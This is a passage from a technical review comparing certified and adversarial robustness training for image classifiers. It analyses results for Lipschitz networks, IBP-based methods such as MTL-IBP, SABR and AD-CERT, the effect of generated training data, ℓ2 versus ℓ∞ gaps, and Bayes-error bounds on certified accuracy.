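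Every epoch still contained 50,000 images, 30% real and 70% generated. The table shows certified test accuracy in percent for each architecture's longest training run, using the largest versions of LOT and GloroNet.

| Network | Norm and radius | Real images only | 1 million generated | 5 million generated | 10 million generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-dist Net | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 34.00 | 37.53 | 37.20 | 37.03 |
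| SortNet with dropout | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.05 | 40.70 | 40.23 | 40.65 |
| SortNet without dropout | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 36.50 | 41.76 | 41.52 | 41.78 |
| LOT | ℓ2, 36/255 | 64.39 | 68.93 | 69.05 | 69.03 |
| GloroNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | 65.21 | 68.05 | 68.12 | 68.11 |

The first million generated images helped every network, but the next nine million added almost nothing. SortNet without dropout gained the most, 5.28 points, partly because it had the most overfitting to correct. Certified accuracy generally rose more when the generated images closed more of the generalization gap. On CIFAR-100, which has fewer real images per class, SortNet's certified accuracy rose from 9.20% to 17.28%.

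Certified accuracy sometimes improved without better classification. LOT's clean accuracy rose from 76.62% to 81.42%, but SortNet's clean accuracy without dropout stayed at about 55%. SortNet gained certified accuracy because its correct predictions on new images became more robust.

Adversarial training benefits from far more data. Altstidl and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which two WideResNets gained about 2.6 points of accuracy under attack when the number of generated images rose from one million to 100 million. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), training the current record holder on its 300 million generated images took more than 10^21 arithmetic operations. The scaling law fitted to such networks levels off near 90% accuracy under attack. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 operations, a billion times as many, so returns diminish steeply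 for adversarial training too.

Brau and colleagues also write that the certified accuracy of Lipschitz networks improves steadily with the number of generated images. The table above doesn't support this beyond one million. When Prach and Lampert trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set added about five points of certified accuracy, and they report that the trend continues with generated images. Going from 50,000 images to just over a million is more than four doublings, which at that rate would add over 20 points. Altstidl and colleagues saw gains of two to five points, so in their experiments a generated image helped much less than a new real one would have.

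Larger Lipschitz networks may still need the extra data. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales such networks up to a billion parameters. Without generated images, making the networks larger eventually raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, so the researchers added generated images. Altstidl and colleagues found that larger versions of LOT and GloroNet did better with generated images, but using more than one million made little difference at any network size.

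### Why the gains flatten

Altstidl and colleagues suggest that 1-Lipschitz networks eventually have no overfitting left for extra data to correct. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) proves that, as the training set grows, the training loss of such networks approaches their test loss. Once the two are equal, more images of the same kind cannot help, and the network can improve only by fitting the data better. This agrees with the measurements, in which enough generated images removed most of the generalization gap in all four architectures. SortNet's training accuracy must then be close to its test accuracy of 55%, which is severe underfitting.

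The theorem doesn't explain why the gains stop at about a million images, because the number needed depends on the dataset. It also doesn't explain the contrast with adversarial training, because the training loss of an ordinary network of fixed size with bounded weights also approaches the test loss as the training set grows. Altstidl and colleagues suggest that adversarial training needs more images to close its generalization gap, which is plausible because adversarially trained networks can fit their training sets closely.

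They also mention that overlap between classes may limit certified accuracy. But overlap would limit every robust classifier, including the adversarially trained network that is 74% accurate under attack at the same radius. Overlap therefore cannot explain why SortNet reaches only 42%, unless attacks miss a very large number of vulnerable images.

Short training may explain some of the flattening in LOT. Its longest run drew 21 million generated images over 600 epochs, so it used each image in a pool of 10 million only about twice. With that pool, training for 600 epochs instead of 200 raised certified accuracy from 67.58% to 69.03%. Short training doesn't explain the flattening in SortNet, which trained for 6,000 epochs and used each image about 21 times.

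Certified networks also differ from adversarially trained ones in how accuracy changes during training. In the Lipschitz experiments, certified accuracy at the last epoch was always within half a percentage point of its peak, with or without generated images. These networks can have a large generalization gap, as SortNet does without dropout, but they don't show the late fall in test accuracy that Rice and colleagues found in adversarially trained ones.

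### Generated images and MTL-IBP

Only one of these experiments used an interval loss, and it gave the opposite result. Altstidl and colleagues trained networks with MTL-IBP at 8/255, weighting the adversarial and IBP losses equally, and found that generated images sharply reduced certified accuracy. The table shows clean and certified test accuracy in percent. Some figures cover only part of the test set because verification stopped after 24 hours.

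| Generated images | Clean, 260 epochs | Certified, 260 epochs | Clean, 520 epochs | Certified, 520 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.69 | 35.08 | 54.68 | 35.95 |
| 100,000 | 57.70 | 32.04 | 55.88 | 34.57 |
| 200,000 | 66.04 | 21.07 | 57.34 | 33.05 |
| 500,000 | 79.31 | 0.34 | 68.63 | 17.57 |
| 1 million | – | – | 79.10 | 0.54 |
| 10 million | 94.82 | 0.00 | 95.09 | 0.00 |

Altstidl and colleagues conclude that MTL-IBP cannot benefit from generated data, but they do not explain why certified accuracy collapsed. Overfitting is an unlikely cause, because clean test accuracy rose to 95%, above the 91.27% that Mao and colleagues got from CNN7 with ordinary training. Training with an IBP loss at the full radius has never produced clean accuracy close to this, and a PGD attack quickly broke the networks that had 0% certified accuracy. These networks behave like ones that had hardly any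 robust training.

The most likely explanation is a fault in the schedule that gradually raises the training radius from zero. If the number of steps in this schedule grows with the whole dataset, while each epoch still contains only 50,000 images, then training on a large dataset ends long before the radius reaches 8/255. Doubling the epochs should then roughly cancel the effect of doubling the dataset, and the table shows this pattern. Certified accuracy was 0.34% with 500,000 generated images and 260 epochs, and 0.54% with a million images and 520 epochs. Clean accuracy was also nearly equal, at 79.31% and 79.10%.

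If this explanation is right, the experiment doesn't show whether IBP-trained networks can use more data. Someone would have to repeat it with a schedule that reaches the full radius. Since these networks already seem to underfit at 8/255, generated images probably wouldn't help them much there. The images might help more at 2/255 or on TinyImageNet, where an L1 penalty improved certified accuracy.

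## Which data and perturbations widen the gap?

Certified training falls much further behind adversarial training when the limit applies to the Euclidean (ℓ2) length of the whole perturbation instead of to each pixel. Under the ℓ2 limit, the gap also grows quickly with the radius. On synthetic data, bringing the classes closer together widens the gap too. Overlap between classes, another proposed cause, limits both kinds of training and so cannot explain the difference between them.

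### Pixel limits and Euclidean limits

Most of the evidence comes from the AutoAttack comparison by De Bartolomeis and colleagues, whose results missing proofs do not affect. For each dataset, they trained one architecture adversarially and with up to four certified methods: IBP, a faster version of IBP, CROWN-IBP (which mixes IBP with tighter linear bounds) and COAP, which has the tightest relaxation of the four. The table compares the adversarially trained network with the certified network that did best under attack. Accuracies are in percent, and a negative gap means the certified network did better.

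| Dataset | Norm and radius | Attacked accuracy, adversarial training | Attacked accuracy, best certified training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.1 | 97.9 | 98.3 | −0.4 |
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 90.5 | 94.2 | −3.7 |
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.4 | 67.9 | 89.6 | −21.7 |
| MNIST | ℓ2, 0.75 | 96.5 | 90.0 | 6.5 |
| MNIST | ℓ2, 1.25 | 90.8 | 69.8 | 21.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 62.2 | 57.3 | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 49.4 | 41.5 | 7.9 |
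| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 30.2 | 32.7 | −2.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 9/255 | 78.3 | 76.7 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 70.2 | 55.3 | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 72/255 | 61.4 | 37.0 | 24.4 |

The paper reports a gap of up to 15 points on CIFAR-10, but the best certified method trails by that much only under ℓ2. Under ℓ∞ at 2/255, only plain IBP trails by that much. On TinyImageNet, the gap in clean accuracy reached 35 points.

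The negative gaps under ℓ∞ are probably due in part to weak baselines. The adversarially trained MNIST network kept 90.5% accuracy at radius 0.3, whereas the two in CTBENCH kept 93.8% and 95.0%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the baseline's 30.2% is 12 points below the best in CTBENCH, although the CTBENCH network was also much larger. With stronger baselines, the negative gap on MNIST at 0.3 would disappear and the usual gap would return on CIFAR-10.

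Weak baselines cannot explain the ℓ2 results, because a stronger baseline would only widen those gaps. Interval bounds fit ℓ2 perturbations badly. The smallest box around an ℓ2 ball of radius 36/255 allows every pixel to change by 36/255 at once. In 3,072 dimensions, the box's corners are 55 times as far from the image as the ball's surface. A verifier can avoid this in the first layer by bounding each neuron over the ball itself, but IBP then replaces the result with a box before the second layer. Mao and colleagues say they left ℓ2 out of their benchmark partly because it is difficult to track a ball through linear and ReLU layers.

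The method with the tightest bounds was also the best in every ℓ2 row of the table. On CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, COAP kept 55.3% accuracy under attack and IBP kept 32.0%. So the pattern that Jovanović and colleagues found at large ℓ∞ radii, where looser bounds train better networks, does not hold for ℓ2.

### Experiments on concentric spheres

To find out what drives the gap, De Bartolomeis and colleagues used a synthetic task with data they could control. Each input lies on one of two spheres with the same centre, and the network has to tell which one. The distance between the spheres is the margin, the smallest possible distance between inputs of different classes. They used spheres in ten dimensions, 500 training points and a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons. They used COAP as the certified training method throughout.

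The first experiment varied how closely the perturbations align with the shortest path to the decision boundary, which for the spheres runs straight towards or away from the centre. The attacker could move up to a fixed distance along any one of k random, mutually perpendicular directions. With more directions, it is more likely that one points nearly towards the boundary. In ten dimensions, the cosine of the angle between the shortest path and the closest permitted direction averages about 0.26 when k = 1 and about 0.6 when k = 10.

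This set-up also makes it possible to measure robust accuracy without a sophisticated attack, since a search along each line finds the worst point. As k grew, the gap on the spheres widened to as much as 45 points in robust accuracy and 25 in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the largest gaps were 5 points in robust accuracy and 15 in clean accuracy.

But the experiment does not isolate alignment, because each added direction also gives the attacker more options and COAP a larger set to enclose. An earlier workshop paper, *Certified Defences Hurt Generalisation* (De Bartolomeis, 2022), lists alignment as one of two suspected causes, along with the large number of constraints that the methods relax. A cleaner test would allow a single direction and change only its angle to the shortest path.

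The other two factors were the perturbation radius and the margin. The gap on the spheres grew steadily with the radius. It also grew as the margin shrank, up to 35 points in robust accuracy and 30 in clean accuracy. These findings overlap because scaling the data and the perturbations by the same factor leaves the task unchanged, so halving the margin at a fixed radius is much like doubling the radius at a fixed margin.

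Radius matters less consistently for images. The ℓ2 gap on CIFAR-10 rises at every step, but under ℓ∞ even COAP's own gap rises from 4.9 points at 2/255 to 10.3 at 4/255, then falls to 7.7 at 8/255. At that radius COAP misclassifies 73% of the clean images, so it has little accuracy left to lose. The evidence on margin comes entirely from synthetic data, because changing the margin of a real image dataset means changing the images. Comparing real datasets under ℓ∞ doesn't support the synthetic result. At a radius of 0.4, the boxes around the closest MNIST images of different classes overlap, yet the best certified network did better under attack there than the adversarially trained one.

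### Unstable neurons as the link

De Bartolomeis and colleagues propose that all three factors work through unstable neurons, which are ReLUs that switch within a perturbation region. A larger radius or a smaller margin leaves less room for the decision boundary, so the network needs more linear pieces to represent it. More pieces mean more unstable neurons, which loosen the relaxation. The enlarged region that certified training uses may then cross the true boundary, in which case the loss penalizes the network for errors that no permitted perturbation could cause.

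A larger perturbation radius ε can require a more complex decision boundary. Suppose two classes lie on concentric circles of radius 10 and 22, and a polygon has to separate them while staying at least ε away from both. A triangle is enough for ε = 0, but the polygon needs 7 sides for ε = 5 and 20 sides for ε = 5.9, just below the limit of 6.

The measurements fit this account. The number of unstable neurons, added up over training, rose with alignment and radius on both the spheres and CIFAR-10, and it rose as the margin shrank on the spheres. The researchers set the radius and margin on the spheres, so these experiments show that both factors widen the gap for COAP. But they show only a correlation between the gap and unstable neurons. A larger perturbation would make more neurons switch whether or not the switching did any harm. The count also relies on computed bounds, so loose bounds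 raise it even if no more neurons switch.

De Bartolomeis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot test the link directly, because nobody can change the number of unstable neurons in a network while holding everything else fixed. The certified networks in CTBENCH are also evidence against a simple version of the link, because at 2/255 those with more unstable neurons had higher certified accuracy.

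### Images that defeat every certified network

If some images are inherently hard to certify, different certified networks should fail on the same ones. Mao and colleagues checked this with six networks, each trained with a different certified method. For each test image, they counted how many of the networks a verifier could certify, then compared the counts with those expected if the networks failed independently. Each row of the table covers 10,000 images.

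| Dataset and radius | Certified for none of the six | Expected | Certified for all six | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 93 | 0 | 9,743 | 9,062 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 452 | 0 | 9,180 | 6,816 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 2,350 | 35 | 4,311 | 507 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5,206 | 766 | 2,268 | 18 |

On MNIST at radius 0.3, the best of six networks had 605 uncertified images, and 452 of these, about three quarters, were uncertified for all six. Architecture explains little of this overlap. A five-layer network and CNN7, both trained with IBP, had 771 and 620 uncertified images at the same radius. They shared 526 of these, about eleven times as many as if their failures were independent. The verifier matters even less, since two verifiers disagreed on only 15 CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 and 9 at 8/255.

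Mao and colleagues infer that each image may have an intrinsic difficulty, and suggest training on easy images before hard ones. That is plausible, but all six methods use interval bounds, so the difficulty could be specific to those bounds. Independence is also a weak baseline, because any set of reasonable classifiers will tend to fail on the same blurred or ambiguous images.

The shared failures can explain the gap only if adversarially trained networks succeed on many of those images. Mao and colleagues did not report how many such images there were. At 8/255, their best adversarially trained network failed under attack on 5,752 images, which could include all 5,206 shared failures.

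The other images show that the limit differs among certified networks. At 8/255, the verifier certified at least one of the six networks on 47.9% of the images, compared with 35.4% for the best single network. A single network may not be able to reach the combined figure. For example, ten useless classifiers that each always predict a different class would together be provably right on every image.

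### Do overlapping classes cap certified accuracy?

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, attribute the limit on certified robust accuracy to the data. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier can reach, and it is above zero whenever the same input can belong to more than one class. For example, a small photograph of an animal seen from behind might show a cat or a dog.

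Requiring robustness raises the unavoidable error even when the classes do not overlap. Suppose inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, with negative numbers in one class and positive numbers in the other. A threshold at 0 classifies every clean input correctly. But at a perturbation radius of 0.1, an attacker can push any input between −0.1 and 0.1 across the threshold. The error under attack is therefore 10%, and moving the threshold does not reduce it.

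For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Zhang and Sun calculate that certified accuracy cannot exceed 67.49%. The best method they cite reached 62.84%, and the best CNN7 result since then is 65.08%.

But they define the unavoidable robust error as the lowest robust error any classifier can achieve, which doesn't depend on a verifier. A valid cap would therefore limit the true robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks just as much. A follow-up, *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024), likewise treats Bayes error as a limit on clean accuracy and on several kinds of robust accuracy. The cap could help explain the gap only if attacks greatly overestimated the robustness of adversarially trained networks.

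Measured accuracies also make the 67.49% cap hard to believe. The best adversarially trained CNN7 in CTBENCH kept 72.42% accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports 74% at 8/255, and an image that is robust at 8/255 is also robust at 2/255. If the cap were right, AutoAttack would have to be missing counterexamples for more than 6% of all test images at 8/255, even though that radius is four times as large.

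The way Zhang and Sun estimated the distribution of each class's images could explain the conflict. They placed a smooth bump on each known image and added the bumps up. CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class in a space of 3,072 dimensions, so the bumps may overlap where the real classes do not.

The formula behind the cap also applies the perturbation twice, so it is not a valid upper bound in general. For example, if one class always has the value 0 and another always has the value 2.5, perturbations of radius 1 spread them over the intervals from −1 to 1 and from 1.5 to 3.5. A threshold at 1.25 separates these intervals and is therefore perfectly robust. But the formula takes the inputs already spread over these intervals and counts as lost every one within 1 of the other interval. That is a quarter of them, which gives a cap of 75% on a task where 100% is possible.

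Zhang and Sun cite a relabelling project in which human annotators disagreed about the labels of over a third of the CIFAR-10 images, to answer the objection that real image classes are well separated. This is good evidence that some labels are uncertain, but Zhang and Sun themselves estimate the Bayes error without perturbations at only 3.1% to 5.2% for CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images.

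A more reliable approach is to work directly with a finite set of images. If the perturbation regions of two images from different classes overlap, no classifier can be robust on both. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) pair up as many of these conflicting images as possible, using each image once. Each pair forces at least one error, so with 2,000 images in each of two classes, 100 pairs would mean a robust error of at least 100 in 4,000, or 2.5%.

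Bhagoji and colleagues applied this to pairs of classes from MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. Under ℓ∞ they found the classes "very well separated", so the bounds were not very informative. Under ℓ2, adversarial training on the CIFAR-10 pair still worked up to a radius of about 1.5, over five times the largest ℓ2 radius that De Bartolomeis and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. Overlap is therefore an unlikely cause of the large ℓ2 gaps on that dataset.

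Adversarially trained networks also fall short of the best possible classifier, and the shortfall grows with the radius. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) extended the method to more than two classes in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* and found a much larger shortfall than with two. These bounds describe known images, so part of the shortfall may reflect the difficulty of classifying new ones.

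Attacks at 8/255 sometimes change what an image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues asked people to classify attacked CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best network. From this small study, they estimate that human accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, because about a tenth of the attacked images no longer fit their original labels. This kind of limit applies to every training method, but it is far above the record accuracies of 74% under attack and 42% certified.

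## What happens as training puts less weight on provability?

MTL-IBP and SABR each have a setting that runs from adversarial training at 0 to pure IBP training at 1. Lowering this setting raises clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, certified accuracy also rises at first, peaks at a setting of about 0.01 or less, and then collapses. At radius 8/255, certified accuracy hardly changes between 1 and 0.5, then falls below 0.5. Certified networks therefore lose accuracy largely because training has to keep the IBP term strong enough for current verifiers to certify them.

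### Certified accuracy at different settings

For MTL-IBP the setting is the weight on the IBP loss, and for SABR it is the radius of the small box as a share of the full training radius. De Palma and colleagues trained CNN7 on CIFAR-10 with many values of each. The table shows some of their results, in percent. The figures for pure IBP come from CTBENCH, which uses different code, so comparisons with those rows are approximate.

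| Radius | Training loss | Setting | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP | 1 | 67.49 | 55.99 |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 0.007 | 79.26 | 63.33 |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 0.003 | 79.86 | 62.43 |
| 2/255 | SABR | 0.01 | 79.69 | 63.33 |
| 2/255 | SABR | 0.003 | 81.48 | 60.01 |
| 8/255 | IBP | 1 | 48.51 | 35.28 |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 0.5 | 53.35 | 35.44 |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 0.3 | 57.15 | 33.84 |
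| 8/255 | SABR | 0.7 | 51.95 | 35.01 |
| 8/255 | SABR | 0.4 | 57.23 | 33.47 |

At a radius of 2/255, the best settings are in the bottom 1% of the range. Going from pure IBP to a weight of 0.007 raises clean accuracy by 12 points and certified accuracy by 7 points. Once certified accuracy has peaked, lowering the setting further raises clean accuracy but reduces certified accuracy. For example, shrinking SABR's box from 1% to 0.3% of the radius raised clean accuracy by 1.8 points and lowered certified accuracy by 3.3 points. At a setting of 0, which is adversarial training, De Palma could certify only 1.2% of images.

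At 8/255, lowering the weight on provability from 1 to 0.5 raises clean accuracy by about five points and does not change certified accuracy. Lowering it further to 0.3 raises clean accuracy by another 3.8 points but lowers certified accuracy by 1.6 points.

A weight of 0.007 has more influence than it seems to, because IBP losses can be very large. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) reports an average IBP loss of about one million for a CNN7 trained with ten-step PGD at 8/255. Guessing among ten classes gives a cross-entropy of only 2.3. Weighted by 0.007, an IBP loss of one million would still contribute 7,000, so training has to tighten the bounds a great deal before the adversarial term matters.

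Attacked accuracy usually rises as the weight on provability falls, as it did in CTBENCH at 2/255, but in some experiments by De Palma and colleagues it peaked at an intermediate weight.

### How the verifier affects the best weight

The best weight depends on which verifier will check the network. For an MTL-IBP network trained at 2/255 with a weight of 0.004, De Palma and colleagues certified no images with IBP alone, 51.35% with the better of IBP and CROWN, and 63.24% with branch and bound. Someone with only IBP would need a far larger weight and have to accept a less accurate network. At 8/255 with a weight of 0.5, IBP alone certified 34.64%, and branch and bound raised this only to 35.44%. De Palma and colleagues think larger weights help at larger radii because branch and bound is less effective there.

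We earlier split the gap into vulnerability and missing proofs, but the difficulty of proof is also an indirect cause of the vulnerability. At 8/255, few proofs are missing for the finished certified network, and most of the gap is real vulnerability. Trainers accept that vulnerability because a network trained with less IBP weight would be too hard to verify. With a perfect verifier, they could drop the IBP term, train adversarially, and certify every image on which the network is robust. Most of the gap would then disappear, provided that attacks measure the robustness of adversarially trained networks roughly correctly.

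Another experiment shows that the attack in MTL-IBP contributes more to certified accuracy at a radius of 2/255 than at 8/255. De Palma and colleagues replaced the attacked images in the loss with clean ones and raised the IBP weight to make verification easier. At 2/255, certified accuracy fell from 63.24% to 36.09%, so the attack had provided much of the network's robustness. At 8/255, it fell only from 35.44% to 33.62%, so the IBP term produces nearly all of the certified accuracy at that radius.

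A training loss can produce a good network without accurately estimating the worst-case loss. De Palma and colleagues compared the two losses on 100 held-out images, using 15 seconds of branch and bound per wrong class to estimate the worst-case loss. The best networks generally didn't come from the weight that brought the two closest together. Their training losses were higher than the estimate at 2/255 and lower at 8/255.

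### Preventing catastrophic overfitting

The same losses can also train networks to resist attacks when no proof is needed. De Palma, Durand and colleagues tuned the weight for accuracy under attack, first to see whether it could prevent catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on a fast single-step attack such as FGSM suddenly drops to almost zero accuracy under PGD. With an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, the collapse came about halfway through 30 epochs at 8/255, and by the third epoch at 24/255.

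Earlier research links the collapse to a loss that bends sharply inside the perturbation box. FGSM's single large step works only if the loss is close to linear. Tight interval bounds limit how much the outputs can vary in the box, so an IBP term might keep the loss closer to linear.

Adding an IBP term did prevent the collapse at both radii. It worked with MTL-IBP and with Exp-IBP, a variant that multiplies powers of the two losses:

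(adversarial loss)^(1 − α) × (IBP loss)^α

It also worked with ForwAbs, a penalty on interval widths that takes less compute. ForwAbs computes the widths as if every ReLU passed its input through unchanged, which takes only one extra pass through the network. The researchers chose the weights by looking at test images, so this first experiment shows only that prevention is possible.

They found the same effect in the networks that De Palma and colleagues had trained for certification. On CNN7 at 8/255, training on the single-step attack alone failed, leaving 0% accuracy under AutoAttack, and adding IBP raised the accuracy to 36.50% in the best published network that combined the two. At 2/255, training on the single-step attack alone worked and reached 74.46%. Adding IBP lowered accuracy there, with the best combined network five points behind, although that network had trained on a multi-step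 attack.

### Comparison with multi-step training

The next experiment tested whether a single-step attack with an IBP term could replace multi-step attacks, which take more compute. The table shows percent accuracy under AutoAttack for CNN7 after 160 epochs, averaged over five runs. N-FGSM adds random noise before the FGSM step, and Exp-IBP uses N-FGSM as its attack.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
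|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.76 | 7.13 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Exp-IBP | 38.44 | 20.72 | 14.79 | 3.25 |
| IBP | 29.43 | 21.72 | 16.73 | 3.78 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 37.32 | 18.19 | 11.47 | 5.52 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 40.14 | 21.13 | 15.14 | 6.15 |

On CIFAR-10, Exp-IBP did better than five-step PGD at every radius and slightly worse than ten-step PGD. The IBP weight was 0.005 at 8/255 and 0.75 at the larger radii, so larger radii again needed more of it.

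At 24/255, the usual gap is reversed. IBP bounds certified 16.56% of images for the IBP network, more than the 15.14% that the ten-step PGD network still classified correctly under attack. This result has little practical use because the IBP network classified only 23.5% of clean images correctly, compared with 40.0% for the PGD network. A stronger adversarial method might also put adversarial training back ahead.

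For Exp-IBP at 8/255, the best weight for certified accuracy can be very different from the best weight for accuracy under attack. With a weight of 0.5, De Palma and colleagues got 53.97% clean and 35.04% certified accuracy. With a weight a hundred times smaller, De Palma, Durand and colleagues got 76.30% clean and 38.44% attacked accuracy, but zero certified accuracy using IBP. The attacked accuracy is only about two points higher than that of the best published certifiable network of this kind, while the clean accuracy is 22 points higher.

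On CIFAR-100, every certified training variant did worse than even five-step PGD. The researchers attribute this to the larger number of classes. On SVHN, N-FGSM did not collapse on its own, but adding MTL-IBP made it collapse at 12/255.

Network depth was another obstacle. With a shorter, 30-epoch schedule on CIFAR-10 at 24/255, Exp-IBP matched ten-step PGD on a five-layer network (15.26% against 15.28%) but trailed it on the 18-layer network (13.67% against 15.83%). Before training, the average IBP loss was about 10,000 on the five-layer network and 2 × 10^16 on the 18-layer network. Pure IBP training was unusable on the deeper network, and MTL-IBP worked best there with a weight of around 10^−8.

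In CTBENCH, certified training had already slightly beaten plain PGD under attack, with SABR keeping 36.11% accuracy at 8/255 and the PGD network 35.93%. The lead means little because the benchmark's PGD network is weak. EDAC reached 42.48%, and even single-step N-FGSM does better than SABR on this architecture.

### AD-CERT

AD-CERT, the method by Melis and colleagues that trains a certified student to copy an adversarially trained teacher, keeps MTL-IBP's IBP term and changes only the adversarial one. The student minimizes

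(1 − α) × KL(teacher's probabilities on x, student's probabilities on x + δ) + α × IBP loss.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they move further apart. A PGD attack on the student generates δ.

Ordinary adversarial training keeps lowering its loss by pushing the right class's score further above the others. AD-CERT's adversarial term instead has a finite target. If the teacher assigns 60% to "cat" and 30% to "dog", the student's two scores should differ by ln 2, or about 0.69. Melis and colleagues suggest the finite target makes the loss smoother and easier to combine with IBP.

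The table compares AD-CERT with the best adversarially trained networks in CTBENCH, using the earlier split into a vulnerability term and a proof term. The last column gives the gap for the best certified networks in CTBENCH. Accuracies are in percent and the other columns in percentage points.

| Dataset and radius | Attacked accuracy | Certified accuracy | Vulnerability term | Proof term | Gap | Earlier gap |
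|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.55 | 98.53 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 94.64 | 93.98 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 68.39 | 65.08 | 4.03 | 3.31 | 7.34 | 8.01 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 36.69 | 35.84 | 5.79 | 0.85 | 6.64 | 7.07 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 31.14 | 28.19 | 2.02 | 2.95 | 4.97 | 5.43 |

AD-CERT removes 6% to 8% of the gap on the photographs. On TinyImageNet it cut the vulnerability term from 4.67 to 2.02 points, but the proof term rose from 0.76 to 2.95. Part of that rise may come from a difference in testing, since Melis and colleagues used AutoAttack and CTBENCH used a slightly stronger search on its certified networks. Still, a better verifier could now raise certified accuracy there by up to three points. When Melis and colleagues lowered the IBP weight further on this dataset, accuracy on clean and attacked images kept rising while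 certified accuracy fell steeply.

The teacher's robustness may matter less than the method's name suggests. At 8/255, using a teacher without adversarial training gave 35.37% certified accuracy, compared with 35.84% using the robust teacher. MTL-IBP averaged 35.05% over three runs in the same code. Some of the benefit may therefore come from training on probabilities instead of hard labels.

Melis and colleagues also trained students without the IBP term, which gives a direct measure of its effect on accuracy. At 2/255, accuracy under attack was 73.62% without the term and 68.38% with it. At 8/255, it was 41.64% without the term and 36.46% with it. The term lowered accuracy under attack by 5.2 points at both radii, but it lowered clean accuracy by 9.4 points at the smaller radius and 23.6 at the larger. The teacher at 8/255 kept 42.48% under attack, less than one point more than the student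 trained without the IBP term, so distillation accounts for little of the six-point gap between the teacher and the certified student.

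## Is the gap smaller for other kinds of certificate?

The gap is smaller in some settings, but no certificate closes it. SortNet's guarantee comes from the design of the network, so it needs no bound propagation at test time. It certifies 40.39% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, about two points below the accuracy of an adversarially trained CNN7 under attack. At 2/255 it trails by 16 points, about twice as much as the best interval-trained CNN7 in CTBENCH. Under ℓ2 limits, certificates that avoid bound propagation do much better than interval and convex bounds, so relaxations probably cause much of the large ℓ2 gap.

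### The certified radius of a Lipschitz network

A network is L-Lipschitz if its outputs never change by more than L times the change in its input. Under ℓ∞, a perturbation of radius ε then moves each class score by at most Lε. Let M be the lead of the top score over the runner-up. The top score can fall by Lε and the runner-up can rise by Lε, so the prediction is safe while 2Lε is below M. This gives

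certified radius = M / (2L).

Under ℓ2, the Lipschitz constant L limits how far the whole vector of scores can move for a given change in the input. If the top score leads by M, the shortest move that ties the top two scores shifts each by M/2 and has length M/√2, so the certified radius is M/(√2 · L). Computing either this certificate or the ℓ∞ one takes one run of the network. SortNet has L = 1 under ℓ∞, so it certifies an image at 8/255 if the top score leads by more than 16/255, or about 0.063.

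A Lipschitz certificate usually understates the true radius, partly because designers bound L by multiplying the constants of the layers. In the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the layers have constants 1 and 2, so the product is 2, but the network computes |x|, whose slope is never steeper than 1. IBP loses the same factor of two here. On an ordinary ReLU network, IBP certifies every image that the product of the layers' ℓ∞ constants certifies, because both methods add up absolute weights but IBP also keeps track of which intervals are narrow. Lipschitz bounds are useful because designers can build networks around them, even though they are not tighter.

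Even the exact L is conservative at most inputs, because it is the steepest slope anywhere. Suppose a two-class network with a single score has L = 1, and at some image the score is 0.05 and falls with a slope of only 0.1 towards the decision boundary. The boundary is 0.5 away, but the certificate guarantees a radius of only 0.05. The certificate is exact only if the score falls as steeply as L allows all the way to the boundary.

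Training can reduce this loss by fixing L at 1 and rewarding large leads. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a lead of 10.2, but a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 0.07 can erase it. A 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same image.

### What ordinary Lipschitz layers cannot certify

*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) found a severe limit on ℓ∞ certificates for standard networks, meaning those built from affine layers and an activation function applied to each neuron separately. Keeping every layer 1-Lipschitz requires the absolute values of each neuron's weights to add up to at most 1.

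The test cases are Boolean functions, whose d inputs are each 0 or 1. One example is OR, which is 1 if any input is 1. Two different inputs always differ by 1 in some coordinate, so a classifier can be robust at every radius below ½. But a standard Lipschitz network cannot certify a radius above 1/(2d) on all inputs.

For OR, the proof starts with all inputs at 0 and switches on one coordinate at a time, which gives d comparisons:

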